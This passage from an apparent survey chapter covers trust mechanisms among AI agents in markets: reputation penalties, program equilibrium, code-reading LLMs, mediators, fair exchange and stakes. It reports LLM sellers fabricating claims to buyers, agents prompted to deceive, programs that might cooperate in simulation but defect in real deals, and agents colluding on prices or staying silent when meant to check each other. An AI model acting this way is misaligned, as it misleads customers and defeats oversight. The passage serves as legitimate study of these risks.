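where *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold τ forgives the complaints that satisfied buyers make by mistake. The factor 1 + λ*r* makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations, because buyers question their claims less and so complain less about the same lie. Yang and colleagues used a τ of about 0.075 and a λ of about 3.6. A seller with a complaint rate of 5 per cent therefore loses nothing. At 17.5 per cent, a seller loses 0.46*c* if its reputation is perfect and 0.10*c* if its reputation is close to zero.

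The researchers scored each policy by adding the share of buyers misled to the share of sales that honest sellers lost to mistaken complaints. An oracle with perfect information would reduce this total to zero. Of the policies they compared, CARP came closest to zero for all four models. Combined with a second mechanism, SPARC, it closed most of the gap between leaving a liar unpunished and having the oracle. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, but lost 4 to 11 per cent under the other penalties.

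However, the penalty alone hardly changed how much the models lied. It protected buyers mainly by reducing the liars' sales. The models became more honest only when SPARC added a note to their instructions after their reputation fell. The note attributed the fall to a recent change in their listing and told them to reverse it. With a version of the note that stayed in place, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones.

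Yang and colleagues conclude that the models were protecting their own sales and not just following an instruction. Their evidence is that an unrelated note, sent at the same times, had no effect. But the note that worked contained an instruction to undo the change, and no group received that instruction without the penalty, so the experiment can't separate self-interest from obedience. In an open market, the seller's principal controls the agent's instructions and would have to choose to add such a note.

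CARP also depends on a central platform that collects complaints, calculates reputations and can reduce a seller's sales. To set τ without knowing the truth, the platform looks at the sellers with the lowest complaint rates and assumes that the complaints against them are mistakes. This works while nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If most sellers lie, the platform must base its estimate on a smaller share of sellers, and it may not know how small that share should be. The study leaves colluding sellers to future work.

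A seller that knows the threshold can lie just enough to stay below it. In the standard setting, a perfectly calculating seller could mislead only about 2 per cent of buyers this way, and models that tried it lied too much and lost their reputations. The protection fails when misled buyers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones. This is likely with the translation, because a buyer that can't read German may never find out that it was misled.

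## Agents that can read each other's programs

A buyer that can't judge the seller's work may still be able to read the seller's program. In the cases so far, trust depended on the seller's conduct, which the buyer either saw or heard about from others. But a program can also take another program's source code, the text that determines what it does, as input. In theory, this lets two agents cooperate in a single deal with no future business, no reputation and no enforcer.

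Game theorists model this as a program game. Each principal submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither principal can gain by submitting a different one. The payoffs below are from the translation game, in which each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

### Cooperating only with a copy

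R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if its partner's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 and coined the term "program equilibrium". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives this history.

If both principals submit this program, each gets 2. A principal that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Defecting still gives a higher payoff against any fixed action, but here each principal's action depends on the program the other submits.

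The equilibrium is easy to break. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both programs defect if one copy has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Two firms that write their agents separately would almost never produce the same text. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but then its author has to identify every trustworthy program in advance.

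A program can fool a looser check of its text. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which some programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program bases its choice on what its partner will do, regardless of how the partner's code is written. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study one such program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no defector can exploit FairBot.

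Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although this is harder to predict. Each must find a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95 per cent predicted defection.

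The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is rich enough to express statements about programs and proofs. Write □*P* for "*P* is provable". Löb's theorem states that

if the system proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*.

A consistent system can prove □*P* → *P*, which says that *P* is true if it is provable, only for statements *P* that it can prove anyway. For example, if the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent.

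Now suppose the buyer and the seller submit FairBots written differently. Let *A* be "the buyer's program cooperates" and *B* be "the seller's program cooperates".

1. The seller's program cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*, so □*A* → *B*. The buyer's program cooperates if it finds a proof of *B*, so □*B* → *A*.
2. If *A* and *B* are both provable, both are therefore true.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of each part. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true.
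4. Anyone who can read the two programs can carry out steps 1 to 3 inside Peano arithmetic. The system therefore proves □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "*A* and *B*". Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows why this isn't circular, although it looks that way. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ is provable. Then the system can also prove that Ψ is provable, by checking the proof. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and such a proof makes them cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, both cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This argument is therefore a proof of Ψ, so both programs cooperate.

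The same logic can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, because each finds a proof that the other will defect, even though the program seems more generous than FairBot. Critch and colleagues suggest that two institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other could stop cooperating once each can see how the other works.

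No program can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that programs of this kind cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. The search can still take far too long, because the time needed to try every string of characters grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A program that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second, but the right proof depends on how both programs are written. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since checked results about such length-limited programs in the proof-checking language Lean.

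FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits programs that always cooperate. Oesterheld is less sure that FairBot's behaviour is a mistake, because a principal might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and programs that check how others treat unconditional cooperators. The programs that check would then defect against an exploiter.

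### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could also run its partner's code to see what the partner will do. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without running the simulation. Otherwise, the program simulates its partner playing against it and copies the partner's move.

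When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last, so the process ends with probability 1. The program at the last level cooperates, the one above it copies that move, and so on up to the actual game, so both programs always cooperate. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 at ε = 0.1 and 99 at ε = 0.01.

An unconditional defector gets 3 when the program cooperates without looking, and 1 when the program simulates it and copies its defection. It earns

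3ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. Defection therefore doesn't pay if ε is at most 1/2. Partial defection doesn't help either. Against a partner that cooperates with probability *x*, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*, so the partner earns

1 − *x* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*x*] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*x*.

When ε is below 1/2, this is highest at *x* = 1.

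Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. The unconditional cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to checking the partner's last move, but the rounds are simulated before a single deal. The probability of another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the continuation probability δ and must be at least 1/2, as δ had to be when the agents actually met again. A lower ε reduces the loss to defectors but requires more simulations.

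| Program | Payoff with an exact copy | With a reworded copy | With an unconditional cooperator | With an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only with a copy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulate and copy, ε = 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that principals don't have to agree on which method to use. When FairBot meets the simulating program, FairBot can prove from the code that if it cooperates, its partner will too, either without running a simulation or by simulating FairBot and copying its move. Löb's theorem again implies that both cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulating program cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε. PrudentBot must accept a proof that its partner would probably defect against a constant defector.

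With three agents, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, and the process may never end. If each program simulates only one partner, chosen at random, the process ends, but the program can't tell who is to blame for a defection. For example, if a buyer simulates one of two sellers and sees it defect, that seller may have cheated or may have been punishing the other seller.

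Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, let all programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary rounds there are. When a program simulates the others, it gives them a shortened sequence, which places them in an earlier round. Each program can then see the whole imaginary history and punish the right agent. With this shared randomness, programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every agent more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without it, simulation supports many of these outcomes but not all, and nobody has yet determined exactly which.

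### Is this the program that will run?

A seller could show the buyer a FairBot but run a program that always defects. Suppose the buyer assigns probability *r* to the seller running the program it showed. Submitting a FairBot is then worthwhile for the buyer only if *r* is above one half, the same threshold as for *q*, the probability that a seller will do the work. After reading the code, the buyer has to judge which program is on the seller's computer instead of how the seller will behave, and secure hardware may be able to verify the program. But if the program fetches instructions from its principal as it runs, the buyer can't tell what it will do even from a genuine copy.

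The buyer must also be able to work out what the code does. An agent built on a language model is mostly a neural network with billions of weights, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about such a network's output. FairBot would defect against an honest agent of this kind because it couldn't prove that the agent would cooperate.

Simulation avoids this difficulty, since a program can run a network without understanding it. The seller must then let the buyer run its model, and each level of simulation requires another run. The simulated program must also be unable to detect that the deal isn't real. Otherwise, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) warn in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, it might cooperate in simulations and defect in the real deal. Their design hides the level of simulation, but in practice an agent may find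 other clues, such as whether a payment has reached its account.

Neither method can establish that the German is correct, though a proof might establish that the seller's program will translate every page and send the result. In the mathematics, "cooperate" is one of two outputs, but in a market someone has to define cooperation in terms that a program can check.

Agents may often know something about each other without seeing the full code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), agents can cooperate with others that are similar enough to themselves. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency more generally, by giving each program probabilities for which program its partner is running. This information helps only if it changes when the partner switches to defection. Suppose the buyer's program detects such a switch with probability *d* and defects in response. The seller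 earns 3 − 2*d* by switching and 2 by cooperating, so *d* must be at least 1/2 to deter switching. Knowing only that the seller uses a certain company's model doesn't help if cooperative and uncooperative agents both use it.

### Language models that write and read strategies

Principals could avoid inspecting the network by having the language model write a short program that makes the decision. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models can read and write such programs.

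The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. The models had to predict from each strategy's code whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. Replacing every name in the code with a random string lowered this only to 84 per cent, so the model wasn't just recognising familiar labels. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

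The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher. But the strategies weren't written to mislead a reader, whereas a dishonest seller would look for code that the models misjudge. The test also used a partner that always cooperates. A FairBot has the harder task of predicting how a program will treat a partner whose code that program has read.

In the writing test, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play on their behalf. Each program could read its opponent's code while running. The agents played ten matches of ten rounds each. After each match, they saw the results and their opponent's code and wrote new programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which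 two players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other.

All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost a little to the others. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints much, yet they didn't earn much more than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the payoffs to calculate which types would spread if successful ones became more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

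This is weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, a strategy that was surely in the model's training data. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play. To isolate the effect of reading code, an experimenter would need single-round games between agents that never meet again. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier study in which agents trained by trial and error could see each other's policies but didn't settle on cooperation.

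### What the code gives away

An agent's source code may contain information that its principal wants to keep private. Suppose a translation is worth 3 to the buyer and costs the seller 1. If the buyer's program contains the line "pay up to 3", a seller that reads it can ask for just under 3 and keep almost the whole gain from the deal.

Hiding everything can also lead to avoidable conflict. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries disputing a territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack, so the second country refuses the inspection. If the first thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong opponent goes to war. Both would have preferred a settlement based on the army's true strength.

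DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which a program reveals its private information only to a partner whose program also discloses and commits to the agreed action. Otherwise it keeps the information private and punishes the partner. In the example, the second country would admit inspectors only if the first had bound itself not to attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with this ability can reach any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it, including every efficient one.

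They also build a version from programs that simulate other programs. In this version, an agent can gain by deviating, but by at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game. This limit is about 2 per cent of that payoff at ε = 0.01 and 23 per cent at ε = 0.1.

Reading the program may itself reveal the secret, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for the strategy from the private data. They also suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where the copies can read each other completely but can report only what their programs allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. They point out that this needs no mediator, since the agents make all the decisions. Both sides would still have to trust the box.

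### Many equilibria and the race to commit

Readable programs make cooperation possible, but they also support many unequal deals. Suppose the seller's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time if the buyer's program always cooperates, and otherwise defects. The buyer gets 1.2 on average and the seller 2.4. Since the buyer would get only 1 by refusing, this is an equilibrium. The folk theorem raises the same problem, except that here the agents don't need to be patient.

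If the two principals prefer different equilibria, their programs may not match. A buyer's program that requires 60 per cent in the buyer's favour will defect against this seller's, and each gets 1. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot don't show how to settle such bargaining conflicts.

Moving first is an advantage. A seller that publishes an unchangeable program before the buyer writes its own can offer to cooperate only 51 per cent of the time. The buyer then gets 1.02 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it accepts, and the seller gets 2.49. The buyer's best defence is to have already published a program that rejects unfair offers. Each side therefore gains by committing before it has read the other's program, a situation known as a commitment race. If both commit early to incompatible demands, they lose the whole benefit of cooperation, even though each could have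 read the other's code by waiting.

If an agent commits to cooperate unconditionally, its partner would take 3 and leave it 0. One remedy is a commitment that takes effect only when others make a matching one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise, so no state has to go first alone. The parties still have to agree on terms, which is easy when 2 each is the obvious answer and harder when they must choose a price.

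Being able to commit also makes an agent's threats more credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that ransomware would work better if the attacker could guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment. It adds that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives principals a reason to give their agents more control.

### Cooperation against outsiders

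The prisoner's dilemma includes only the two players' payoffs. Suppose two translation agents compete for the same customers, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. Each agent would gain by undercutting the other, and customers would benefit if both cut their prices. If the agents can read each other's programs, each can commit to a high price on condition that the other does the same. They can do this without meeting, communicating or expecting to deal with each other again.

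The same applies to agents that check each other's work. If each would earn a reward for reporting the other's faults, they cooperate by both staying silent, and readable programs can sustain that silence. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as collusion for this reason. In their experiments with populations of programs, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged as more successful programs spread.

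They therefore propose treating transparency as something a designer can control. A principal might want its agent to be readable by a trading partner but not by a rival or by another agent it is supposed to check. Publishing the code to everyone also lets customers and regulators look for collusive conditions, which they can't do if sellers show their programs only to each other.

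## Replacing the trusted third party with a protocol

When two agents can't read each other's programs, they can hire a third party to hold the credits until the translation arrives. The third party charges a fee, and both agents have to trust it. A protocol, a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages, might replace the third party and avoid both drawbacks. Cryptographers and game theorists have found that messages can often replace a third party that gives advice or keeps secrets, but not one that guarantees that neither side ends up with both the credits and the translation.

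### What a mediator does

A mediator is a third party to which agents may delegate their choice of action under a publicly known rule. In the translation game, the mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then an equilibrium for the same reason as submitting a program that cooperates only with its copy.

Most of the theory is about a weaker mediator, which exchanges private messages with the agents but lets them choose their own moves. This mediator can't help in the translation game, because defecting earns an agent 1 more whatever advice it receives. It can help when an agent's best action depends on what the other does, as when two agents want the same hour on a computer and each can yield or insist.

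| First agent's payoff, second agent's payoff | Second yields | Second insists |
|---|---|---|
| First yields | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| First insists | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game chicken. If the agents toss a public coin to decide which of them insists, each averages 3. A mediator can do better by choosing at random among three outcomes (both yield, only the first insists, or only the second insists) and telling each agent only its own move. An agent told to insist knows that the other will yield, and gets 5. An agent told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so it expects 2.5 whether it yields or insists. Neither can gain by ignoring the advice, and each averages 3⅓. The advice has to be private, because an agent that knew both had been told to yield would insist.

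### Two agents and a shuffled list

In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, showed that two agents can replace this mediator by talking before they move. In outline, agents A and B do the following:

1. They agree on a list of the three pairs of moves. A shuffles the list, encrypts every move with a key that only A holds, and sends the result to B.
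2. B picks one encrypted pair. B can't read it, but this type of encryption lets B add a secret random number to its own half and disguise A's half.
3. B returns both halves. A decrypts its own move. B's half decrypts to a meaningless number, which A sends back.
4. B subtracts its secret number and learns its own move.

A doesn't know which pair B picked, and B didn't know the order of the list, so neither controlled the choice. Each agent also has to prove that it followed the rules.

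A learns its move first. If that move is to yield, A could break off the conversation before B learns anything. B must then act without advice, and under the protocol it keeps A's payoff as low as it can. In this game B does so by insisting, which leaves A with at most 1 instead of the 2.5 it expected. Dodis and colleagues stress that cryptography can't enforce honest behaviour here, since a player caught cheating still chooses its own move. Cryptography only lets the other player detect cheating, and the punishment deters it.

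B's threat is believable in this game because A does best to yield if it expects B to insist, and B then gets 5. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, proved that such threats aren't always believable. A protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats only if each agent, whatever advice it receives, expects at least as much as in its worst equilibrium without a mediator. Chicken meets this condition because an agent expects at least 2.5 after any advice and gets 1 in its worst equilibrium. But they constructed games with four or more actions per agent in which a mediated outcome that both agents prefer fails the condition. In those games, a victim would have to hurt itself to punish a cheat, so the cheat has no reason to believe the threat.

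The protocol also depends on cryptographic tools that nobody has proved exist. Hubáček and colleagues showed that replacing the mediator in every game of this sort, even if empty threats are allowed, requires oblivious transfer, a method by which a receiver gets one of several messages without the sender learning which. Some easier cases need only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A moderately faster attack on the underlying problem would force agents to use longer keys, and a fast enough attack would let A or B read what the protocol is supposed to hide.

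### How many agents it takes

Larger groups can often replace a mediator under weaker assumptions. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern published the main results in 2006, and *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) proved matching limits. Both papers allow up to *k* self-interested agents to conspire and up to *t* others to do anything, whether because they are malicious or because nobody knows what they want. The table gives the number of agents, *n*, that can replace a mediator in any game of the type studied.

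| What the agents have | Condition | Agents needed if *k* = 1, *t* = 0 | If *k* = 1, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 4 | 7 |
| Private channels, known payoffs and an effective punishment | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 3 | 6 |
| A way to broadcast to everyone, with a small error allowed | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography, with a small error allowed | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 2 | 5 |
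| Cryptography and a trusted register of public keys, with a small error allowed | *n* > *k* + *t* | 2 | 3 |

A small error means an agent may gain slightly by deviating. Below each threshold, conversation fails in at least one game, although it may still work in others.

Signatures help because they expose contradictions. If three agents talk only in pairs, one can send conflicting messages to the other two, and an agent that hears both accounts can't tell who lied. If agents sign every message, the liar's conflicting messages show that it lied. But someone must vouch for which key belongs to which agent. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they have partly moved trust from the mediator to the register of keys, and suggest that people may find the register easier to trust.

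The thresholds hold only if each agent is a separate party, so Sybils (multiple agents run by one owner) undermine them. Nine agents with private channels can tolerate a coalition of two but not three, so one owner running three of them would exceed the limit.

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, found that when message delays are unpredictable, the first condition in the table rises to *n* > 4*k* + 4*t*, or five agents against a single deviator. An agent waiting for a message can't tell whether the sender is slow or has quit. One remedy is for each agent to leave instructions, much like a will, for what to do if the conversation never ends, but something reliable must then carry them out.

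These methods also let agents calculate a result from private information without revealing it. A buyer that values a translation at 3 and a seller whose work costs 1 could agree to set the price halfway between, at 2, without showing each other their figures. Halpern and Teague point out in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004) that nothing forces an agent to enter its true figure. If the buyer enters 1.5, the price falls to 1.25, which is correct for the figures entered. A human mediator who had to take the buyer's word would set the same price.

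### Why a known last round destroys a shared secret

Many of these protocols split a secret into shares, using a method devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. Suppose three agents own a locked glossary that they want to open only together. An issuer picks the curve *f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + *x*², whose value at zero is the key, 7. It gives each agent one of the curve's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 15 and 22. Two agents cannot work out the key from their shares, because for every possible key there is a curve of this form that passes through both their points. All three together can calculate it as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the shares of two agents also reveal nothing about the key's size.

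Halpern and Teague considered agents that each want the key but also prefer that fewer others get it. Suppose all three are supposed to send their shares at the same moment. If the other two send theirs, an agent that withholds its share is the only one to learn the key. If either of the others doesn't send, the agent learns nothing whether or not it sends its own. Withholding is never worse than sending and sometimes better, so no agent sends its share.

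Spreading the exchange over more rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Backward induction then rules out revealing anything in any round, just as it ruled out cooperation in the ten-round translation contract. Halpern and Teague proved this for every procedure with a known maximum length, assuming that agents repeatedly discard any strategy if another never does worse and sometimes does better. Every standard protocol they could find for joint computation or for exchanging secrets had such a maximum.

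Their solution is to hide which round will reveal the key. Each agent privately tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. By exchanging scrambled information about the coins, the agents learn whether the number of heads is odd but not how each coin landed. An agent sends its share only if the number is odd and its own coin shows heads. If there are three heads, everyone sends and everyone learns the key. If there is one, only one share goes out, which is useless by itself. If there are two or none, nobody sends. In both cases, the issuer hands out fresh shares and the agents try again.

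An agent about to send its share doesn't know whether the other coins are both heads or both tails. If it withholds the share, it alone gets the key when they are heads, but when they are tails the others notice the missing share and stop for good. Suppose the key is worth 3 to an agent that gets it alone, 2 if everyone gets it and 0 if nobody does. At α = 1/2 the two cases are equally likely, so withholding yields 1.5 on average and honesty yields 2. If getting the key alone is worth 10, the agents can lower α to 0.3. Withholding then succeeds only 16 per cent of the time and yields about 1.55 on average, but the expected length of the protocol rises from 40 steps to about 185.

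*Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) notes that the protocol has no fixed limit on how long it can take. It also needs messages that arrive on time and an issuer that everyone trusts to hand out valid shares. It doesn't work for two agents, because each is missing only the other's share.

### Why two agents cannot exchange goods fairly

The buyer and seller are agents, and each holds something the other wants. Suppose both goods are digital, with the buyer holding a signed payment and the seller holding the translated file. An exchange is fair if it always ends with either both agents getting what they were promised or neither getting it, even if one cheats.

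At the start of an exchange, neither agent can get the other's item if its partner stops replying, and by the end both can. Each message adds only to what its receiver has, so one agent must reach this point before the other. That agent can then stop replying and leave the other without the item it wanted. In 1980, Even and Yacobi proved a version of this for contract signing, and in 1999 Pagnia and Gärtner extended it to fair exchange in general.

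Agreeing to send at the same instant doesn't make an exchange fair, because an agent can wait until its partner's message arrives. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange remains impossible even when messages arrive on schedule, unless all the other participants trust an identified participant in advance. That participant may have little to do. In an example from Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, two anonymous parties want to reveal their identities to each other simultaneously, and a third party collects both signed identity cards before forwarding them.

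The theorem concerns what messages can guarantee, not whether the agent that sends last will cheat. The prospect of later deals can still keep a strategic seller honest, so the impossibility matters most for one-off deals and jobs worth more than the seller's future business.

Even a fair coin toss is impossible between two agents. Suppose A sends a sealed bit, B announces a bit, and A then opens the seal. A wins if the bits match. A learns the result first, so it can refuse to open the seal if it has lost. If B then tosses its own coin instead, A gets a second chance and wins three quarters of the time. In 1986, Richard Cleve proved that no protocol completely removes this advantage. With *r* rounds, one side can always bias the result by at least an amount proportional to 1/*r*, so cutting the bias to a tenth takes at least about ten times as many rounds.

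### What it costs to get around the problem

Agents can limit the unfairness by giving up their goods gradually. Suppose a 100-bit key protects each item, and the agents swap keys one bit at a time. Whoever stops early is at most one bit ahead, so the other needs only about twice as much computing to guess the remaining bits. But this is fair only if their computers are equally fast. If 50 bits remain and the seller's data centre can search them in a day, a buyer with a thousandth of the computing power needs nearly three years. The agents must also prove that each bit is genuine. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern cite a result by Boneh and Naor that the time such a protocol takes must depend on how much unfairness the agents will accept.

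Another way is to involve the third party only if someone cheats or crashes. N. Asokan, Victor Shoup and Michael Waidner of IBM called their version "optimistic" for this reason. For example, the buyer first sends a payment promise that a judge could convert into a real payment. The seller checks the promise and sends the file, and the buyer then pays. If the buyer stops after receiving the file, the seller takes the promise to the judge. Their protocol lets either agent force a fair ending without the other's help.

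In *A fair protocol for signing contracts*, the judge makes one short calculation and needs no memory of earlier cases, and the agents may have very different computing power. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) considers dividing the judge's role among several arbiters. All these protocols greatly reduce how often agents need a third party, but somebody still has to be available and honest when a dispute arises.

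A blockchain can take the judge's place. A smart contract is a program that all the computers maintaining a blockchain run, and whose results they all record. The buyer and seller could use one as follows:

1. The seller encrypts the translation, sends it to the buyer, and publishes a fingerprint of the decryption key.
2. The buyer locks its payment in a contract that pays the seller for revealing the key with that fingerprint, and returns the money after a deadline.
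3. The seller reveals the key to collect the payment, and the buyer reads the key from the public ledger.

The seller can't collect without revealing the key. The ledger is itself a third party, so this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. Its validators, the computers that approve new entries, jointly do what the judge did. The agents trust that enough validators follow the rules, and that they don't delay the seller's message past the deadline. The agents also pay fees, and the buyer can't use its money in the meantime. The contract checks only the key, so the seller gets paid even if the encrypted file contains nonsense.

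### How large a stake must be

A stake is a deposit that an agent forfeits if it is found to have misbehaved. Suppose the seller would gain 5 by cheating on a large job, and the buyer has a 25 per cent chance of proving it. A stake of *S* costs a cheat 0.25*S* on average, so it deters cheating only if 0.25*S* is at least 5. The seller must deposit at least 20, four times what it could gain.

| Circumstances | Stake needed |
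|---|---|
| Every cheat loses its stake | 5 |
| One cheat in four loses its stake | 20 |
| The same, and the cheat must also return its gain | 15 |
| One in four, and the cheat also loses future deals worth 9 | 11 |
| One in four, and one honest seller in twenty loses its stake by mistake | 25 |

In the last case, honest sellers lose an average of 1.25 on each such job, a quarter of the 5 they earn by delivering it. Like the limit on advance payments, a stake must account for all the jobs an agent could abandon at once.

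Honest agents also give up whatever else they could have done with the money they stake. Gatta and colleagues include this loss in their model of reputation. Suppose an agent with the best possible reputation handles 100 units of its customers' money in each period, could steal 80, earns a fee of 10 for honest work, and gives up 2 per cent of its stake by locking it away. If starting again costs it nothing, stealing pays more in that period than honest work unless the stake is more than about 71. A smaller stake may be enough if stealing would also lose the agent future business. But Hu and Rong (2025) warn in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that markets that require large stakes will tend to exclude small sellers. They add that stakes don't deter an attacker who is willing to lose money to cause damage.

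### Who decides whether the work was good

The calculation assumes that someone can tell who cheated. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for hiring agents on Ethereum, makes payment depend on that judgment. The client locks the payment in a contract, and the provider submits a reference to its finished work. A third participant, the evaluator, then approves the work, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which returns the money to the client. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client can reclaim the money.

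The client can't withdraw the payment on its own once the provider starts work, so the provider no longer risks working for a client that can't pay. But the standard offers no appeal, and Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily.

The standard also lets clients act as their own evaluators. In the earlier deal at a price of 2, a strategic buyer that has the file rejects it, because not paying raises its payoff from 1 to 3. The seller could withhold the file until payment arrives, but the buyer would then have to judge a translation it hasn't seen.

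An independent evaluator may be biased toward approving work. In the standard's sample code, any fee for the evaluator comes out of the payment, and the evaluator receives it only for approving the work. With a 5 per cent fee on a price of 2, it earns 0.1 for approving a bad translation and nothing for rejecting it. The client can also attach a program, called a hook, that can block approval until the deadline. A dishonest client could use one to get its money back, so the seller has to inspect the hook or rely on the operator's list of permitted hooks. In the sample code, an administrator controls that list and can also replace the contract's code, so users who want no central operator need a version without these powers.

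A participant in the online discussion of *ERC-8183* proposed that evaluators should post stakes too. A random draw, weighted by stake, would assign them to jobs so that clients couldn't choose a friend. The participant noted that an evaluator's loss must exceed its gain from corruption. With a stake of 20 and a 25 per cent chance of exposure, any bribe above 5 is enough to corrupt a strategic evaluator. Someone must still decide whether the evaluator was wrong. A second evaluator or a vote of token holders could do this, but they would face the same difficulty if they couldn't read German.

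The evaluator can also be a program, which removes the risk of bribery. This works only for tasks a program can check, such as a calculation with a known test, and not for tasks like translation.

### What a proof or a chip can show

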